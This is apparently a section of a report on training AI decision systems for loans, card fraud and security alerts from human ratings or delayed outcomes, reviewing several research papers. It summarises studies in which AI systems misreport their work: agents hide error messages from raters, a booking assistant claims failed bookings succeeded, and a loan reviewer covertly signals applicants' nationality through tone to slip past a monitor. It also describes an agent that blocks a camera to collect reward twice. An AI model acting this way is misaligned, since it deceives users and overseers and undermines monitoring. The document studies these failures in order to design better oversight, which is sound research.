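*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this problem. In one of its examples, an AI agent is asked to install software and can hide error messages from the rater, who sees only a log of its work. An empty log could therefore mean either that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried.

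Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because nobody knows to fix it. A rater who thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability $h$ would value that log at $-5h$. This is higher than −4 whenever $h$ is below 80%, so all but the most suspicious raters would teach the agent to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent gets a better rating by making people overestimate its work. In *overjustification*, the agent instead spends effort on proving that it did well, for example by printing a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the truly best policy isn't the top-rated one, and training produces a top-rated policy, then the trained policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same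 to the rater, and that the ratings are plentiful and follow a standard choice model.

The problem also appears in simulations with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant on simulated users' ratings. The assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error.

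One possible remedy is to work out what the rater believed. If people praised the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, training should reward grasping the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the theory of this approach but doesn't test it on real raters. In the 2024 paper's four toy tests, a system given the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough, because if two events always look identical to the rater, the ratings can't show which one the rater would prefer.

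The two problems need different solutions. An organisation can often show a rater more of what an AI agent has already done, though this takes more of the rater's time. Liang and colleagues turned to simulation because nobody can show a rater a default that hasn't happened yet.

### Old verdicts in front of a new model

A model can follow old verdicts without being trained on them. Companies often have software look up similar past cases and show them to a language model along with the written policy. Sharma's fraud investigator, described earlier, could look up such cases.

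Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether a model shown past decisions follows those decisions or the policy. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each one, they wrote near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for approval or denial. They then showed the model three of these near-copies, varying the decisions recorded on them, and had it decide the original request.

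In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts when shown no past cases. It approved it in none of six after seeing three weak requests marked "deny", and in all six after seeing the same three marked "approve".

Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points, from about 19% to 58%. The policy and the facts of every case stayed the same.

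Warning the model reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points with no warning. It fell to 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on recorded decisions, and to 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and an instruction to decide by the written criteria.

The researchers also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column of the table shows a different comparison, in which they removed the recorded decisions and replaced weak past cases with strong ones.

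| Model | Recorded decisions changed from deny to approve | Weak cases replaced with strong ones, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 points | −23.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

The effects in the first column for the last three models could be due to chance. Individual cases can also change even when the average effect is near zero. With a second set of near-copies, "approve" labels made Claude Opus 5.5 more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

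Deleting the recorded decisions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the facts of the past cases affected every model. When the past cases included guests who had no water at all, DeepSeek called ten minutes of hot water a "minor inconvenience". Similarly, a borderline loan application could look worse beside three excellent ones, even if the lender's rules don't involve comparing applicants.

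Wrong past decisions also influenced DeepSeek when a keyword search picked the cases from a database. Reversing every stored decision moved its approvals by 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear shift. But compared with seeing no cases, seeing correctly labelled ones lowered these two models' agreement with human judges by 20 and 15 points, respectively. The three judges had read only the policy, which rarely gave a direct answer, so their consensus isn't objective truth.

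The requests were all chosen to be close calls for DeepSeek, so the effects on ordinary requests are probably smaller. The past cases also had to be very similar to the new request. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's 39-point effect fell to 6 points, a remainder that could be due to chance.

### Loans, card payments and security alerts

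None of these experiments involved lending, card fraud or security alerts. How well the findings apply to those areas depends on whether the AI can influence the person who rates it.

A credit score fitted to old approvals can't have influenced them, because the loan officers decided before the model existed. It copies their mistakes but doesn't learn to cause new ones. An AI that summarizes each application and trains on whether officers accept its recommendation can, like the shopping chatbot, influence the feedback it learns from. It could learn to leave out a worrying debt because officers approve more readily when they don't see it. The same mechanism should apply to lending, but the shopping study's numbers shouldn't be carried over, since they come from small, older models and simulated customers.

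Loan officers may be harder to flatter than chatbot users. A post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. A loan officer neither writes the application nor receives the money. But an officer with a sales target may welcome a reason to approve a loan, and a security analyst with a long queue may welcome a reason to close an alert.

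Lang and colleagues' theory fits security work most closely. An analyst who checks an AI agent's report may not see which searches the agent ran or which failed. In the staged attack described earlier, agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing had happened. If analysts approved such reports and the agent trained on their approvals, it could learn to write confident reports after poor searches. A security team could test this by training one agent on approvals and another on known attacks, then comparing them on a new staged attack.

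A fraud investigator who phones the cardholder already gives something close to hindsight feedback. The danger is greater when an AI's summary makes a payment look ordinary, so the investigator never calls.

Hindsight simulation could also teach a lender's model the wrong lesson even if the simulator were perfect. Suppose raters see a simulated result for each loan, then prefer approval if the borrower repays and refusal if the borrower defaults. Approval would win most comparisons for any applicant with a default rate below 50%, although the lender in the earlier examples breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. This problem hardly arose in the shopping study because a bad purchase lost about as much as a good one gained. A lender would have to record the money gained or lost in each simulation, not just which decision the rater preferred.

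The findings about recorded verdicts probably transfer most directly, since refund and warranty claims resemble disputed card payments. Loan files and security alerts are longer and messier, and Yao and colleagues did not test records of real requests. But any organisation can repeat their experiment on its own system by reversing the recorded decisions on similar past cases and counting how many new verdicts change. The test compares the model's verdicts only with each other, so the organisation doesn't have to wait to learn whether a loan defaults or an alert was a real intrusion.

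## Can a model be trained on the late outcomes instead?

Reversing recorded decisions can show whether a model copies them, but only outcomes can show whether its verdicts are right. Developers who train language models to forecast public events use outcomes directly. They avoid most of the wait by starting with events that are already over:

1. Choose a past date and collect only the news published by then.
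2. Write a question about something still undecided on that date, such as whether a court would rule for the government.
3. Have the model read the news and give a probability.
4. Look up what happened and score the probability.
5. Adjust the model to make better-scoring answers more likely.

The events also have to be more recent than the model's original training data, or it could simply remember the answers.

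### Scoring a probability

A common measure is the *Brier score*, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a model gives a loan a 5% chance of default, it scores 0.0025 if the borrower repays and 0.9025 if the borrower defaults. When the true risk is 5%, that forecast averages

$$0.95\times0.0025+0.05\times0.9025=0.0475$$

A forecast of 2% would average 0.0484, and one of 10% would average 0.0500. A scoring rule like this is called *strictly proper*. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, that reporting the true probability earns a better expected score than any other report.

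Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If a lender penalised the plain gap between $p$ and $y$, an honest 5% forecast would receive an average penalty of 0.095 and a forecast of zero would receive 0.05, so training would push the model to predict that nobody defaults.

### Learning from last year's news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The events resolved days to several weeks after the forecast date. A second language model, with access to later news but not to the forecasts, determined each outcome.

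The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. The model made four attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

The test questions were all from February 2025 or later. Some came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the researchers generated the rest automatically. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts in each probability band are from the share of the forecasted events that happened.

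| Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger. But the starting point was poor, since a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25, and some of the gain may just reflect less overconfidence. The researchers discarded generated questions that the second model could not resolve with high confidence, so events with unclear outcomes are missing from the training data.

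### Waiting one day

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that had not happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, their system issued 500 questions expected to resolve by the next day. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stored its searches, reasoning and forecast. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards (the negative Brier score), and replayed the stored attempts to update the model.

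Over eight days, the forecasts of three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

FutureWorld discarded the questions whose outcomes weren't available on schedule, about 36% of them. A lender that did the same with unfinished loans would over-represent early defaults and early repayments, as described earlier. After a one-day wait, the stored attempts come from nearly the same model that is being updated, but after 18 months they would come from a much older one. FutureWorld also let its models search prediction markets, so they may have learned partly to look up other people's forecasts.

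*AlphaBet* uses each outcome for more training by having a model forecast the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues created 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. On one set of later events, many with more than two possible results, the trained model picked the right result 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. A lender could similarly have a model estimate a loan's risk at application, month three and month six, then score all three estimates when the loan ends. But the same luck would affect all three scores, so they would provide less information than scores from three separate loans.

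The same paper shows that a routine training step, dividing each attempt's reward by the spread of rewards in its group, can spoil a proper score. Suppose a loan's true risk is 5% and the model's attempts cluster closely around 5%. If the borrower repays, the attempts get almost identical Brier scores, so dividing by the spread magnifies the small differences. Repayments then get about 19 times as much weight as defaults, and by the paper's formula training would push the forecast toward about 0.3%. In the paper's experiments, this step made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

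AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard in summer 2026. The contest compared finished systems, so we can't tell from it how much of the bots' progress came from training on outcomes.

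### Why loans and alerts are harder

Court cases and elections have outcomes regardless of what a model predicts, but a loan has one only if the lender approves it. A reward that works well for public events can therefore fail for loans. Suppose a lender lets a model decide on applications and uses FutureWorld's reward, scoring only the loans it approves. Even if the model correctly forecasts a 5% chance of default, it loses an average of 0.0475 points per loan, while a refusal loses nothing, so it would get the best possible total by refusing everyone.

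Rewarding profit would fix that, because a refusal earns zero and the lender knows this immediately. But the model would still get no evidence about how much the lender would have earned from the refused applicants, unless the lender approved some of them at random.

A lender with years of finished loans can start training a model straight away, using each file as it stood on the day of the decision. But the model's forecasts for today's applicants will take as long to test as any other forecasts, and those applicants may differ from the earlier ones.

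Security teams have a different problem, because they may never learn which break-ins they missed. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong. If a team discovers only half of all attacks and labels the rest harmless, a model gets its best average score by reporting half the true risk. Staged attacks avoid this problem but may not resemble real ones.

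Card fraud is the closest match to public events, because most payments go through and most disputes arrive within a few months, although blocked payments have no outcome.

### How many loans it takes

Suppose a lender compares two approval policies, one with a 5% default rate and the other with 6%. If a default costs ten times the profit $g$ on a good loan, the first policy earns $0.45g$ per loan and the second $0.34g$, so the lender would very much like to know which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in default rates at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

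$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.06\times0.94)}{(0.06-0.05)^2}\approx8{,}150$$

finished loans under each policy. At a 70% approval rate, that means more than 23,000 applicants in total. Large differences are much easier to find. Telling 5% from 20% takes only about 73 loans per policy.

The same noise affects training. If the true risk is 5%, a forecast of 6% scores slightly worse than one of 5% when a borrower repays but much better when one defaults, so one default outweighs 17 repayments. A random batch of 100 loans has a 38% chance of containing six or more defaults, which gives the 6% forecast the better score. Over many batches the 5% forecast scores better, and a model can pool evidence across similar borrowers, but a small lender may still have too few loans for the model to learn such fine distinctions.

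### The case against rewarding outcomes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome rewards arrive too slowly and can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses. The paper examines 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 events. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence, picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

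That could mean outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning, or that many of these errors did little harm. With only 30 events, it is hard to tell which. Luck averages out under a proper scoring rule if there are enough cases, so the problem with luck is mainly that outcome rewards need many cases.

A more serious objection is that a model may get good outcomes by a method its developers would reject if they understood it. More data won't fix this, because the method earns a higher reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated loan review.

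The reviewer was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then approved or refused the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

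Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for everything that follows, including a correct decision at the end. The model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched nationalities in other applications and kept the correct decisions the same.

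### Rewarding each step by approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the model to choose each action $a$ in situation $s$ to maximise

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

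In the loan experiment, the MONA model received the same rewards as the ordinary one, but the final decision no longer affected the reward for the rewriting step, so hiding the nationality brought no reward. The model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues made the approval depend on outcomes again. A fixed copy of a model made the final decision from each rewritten application, and they used the result to reward the rewriting. The rewriting model again hid nationality in its tone, and the fixed copy responded to the hints.

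This result conflicts with the hindsight method in the previous section, which improved shopping advice by showing raters simulated consequences. The two methods address different failures. The shopping chatbot misled its rater in a single conversation, which MONA can't prevent because a misleading answer can win approval immediately. In the loan experiment, cheating took two steps, and the model learned to do it because the result was rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future models more capable than people, it will be safer to keep consequences out of the reward and deal with one-step deception in other ways. Their experiment supports the first part of that argument, but it used invented data with an unusually strong incentive to cheat.

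MONA also keeps a model from discovering excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. A lender's model, for example, might miss an unfamiliar but legitimate sign of good credit that no loan officer would approve of using. MONA's developers don't recommend it for current systems.

### When the overseer is wrong

Critics can reply that the overseer's mistakes carry over into the approval. If a loan officer wrongly believes that renters are bad risks, the officer will approve of steps that count against renters, and later repayments will not correct the reward. Under MONA, the model also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good, as MONA's developers acknowledge.

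A more knowledgeable overseer doesn't necessarily help. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to judge the rewritten loan applications. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the model will score well. The lender would then unknowingly reward the cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested imperfect overseers in a simple simulated world. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera pointed at the hole. In the original results, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained model's predictions, the best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

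Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that rarely completes the task may also be too unskilled to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Judgment first, outcomes later

An organisation can also use judgments while it waits and correct them as outcomes arrive. Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting model on written criteria that ignore the outcome. An AI judge graded each stage of the model's research on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. The judge gave a score of −1 for invented facts and other serious errors. The researchers used the outcomes only afterwards, as a test.

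On 126 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the model's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. A new way of organising the model's notes lowered the score to 0.193 without any training, and imitating good examples lowered it to 0.162 before the criteria were used. When the researchers applied the criteria without the new note system, one of two training methods barely improved the model's forecasts on a second benchmark and made them worse on Polymarket. The main tests did not include the same model trained on outcomes, so they don't show which reward works better.

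In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) let judgments and outcomes shape the same set of instructions. Their agent, Milkyway, returns to an open question several times. It compares its earlier attempts, works out what they missed, and writes provisional guidance for the next one. Once the outcome is known, the agent keeps, revises or drops that guidance.

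In one case, Milkyway was forecasting a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei. It found that it had been using the wrong statistic and saved a note about where to look. Its final forecast was 5.24, against a correct answer of 4.48, while versions without this kind of note still forecast about 27. On 35 questions, Milkyway's score rose by 14.0 points between four days and one day before the outcome, compared with 0.9 points for the same agent without saved notes. These gains all came before the outcomes were known. Wei and colleagues did not separately measure whether checking forecasts against known outcomes improves forecasts on new questions, which is the part a lender would most need.

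A simpler way to combine the two is to treat the reviewers' opinion as if it were a certain number of past loans. Suppose reviewers expect 5% of a new type of borrower to default, and the lender gives that opinion the weight of 200 loans. After $n$ loans have run their full term and $d$ of them have defaulted, the estimate is

$$\frac{200\times0.05+d}{200+n}$$

The estimate rises to 6.3% after 9 defaults in the first 100 loans, and to 8.3% after 90 defaults in 1,000. If the lender had given the reviewers' opinion the weight of 5,000 loans, the estimate after the same 1,000 loans would be only 5.7%. The right weight depends on how accurate the reviewers' past forecasts were, which the lender can check if it recorded them.

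A lender could use the same approach to correct an overseer without rewarding the model directly for repayments. If finished loans showed that renters repay as well as homeowners, the lender would change the written criteria, and the overseer would approve or reject steps under the new ones. This should keep some of MONA's protection as long as people read each change and understand the reason for it. If software rewrote the criteria to fit the outcomes, it could bring nationality back in the same way as the prediction market.
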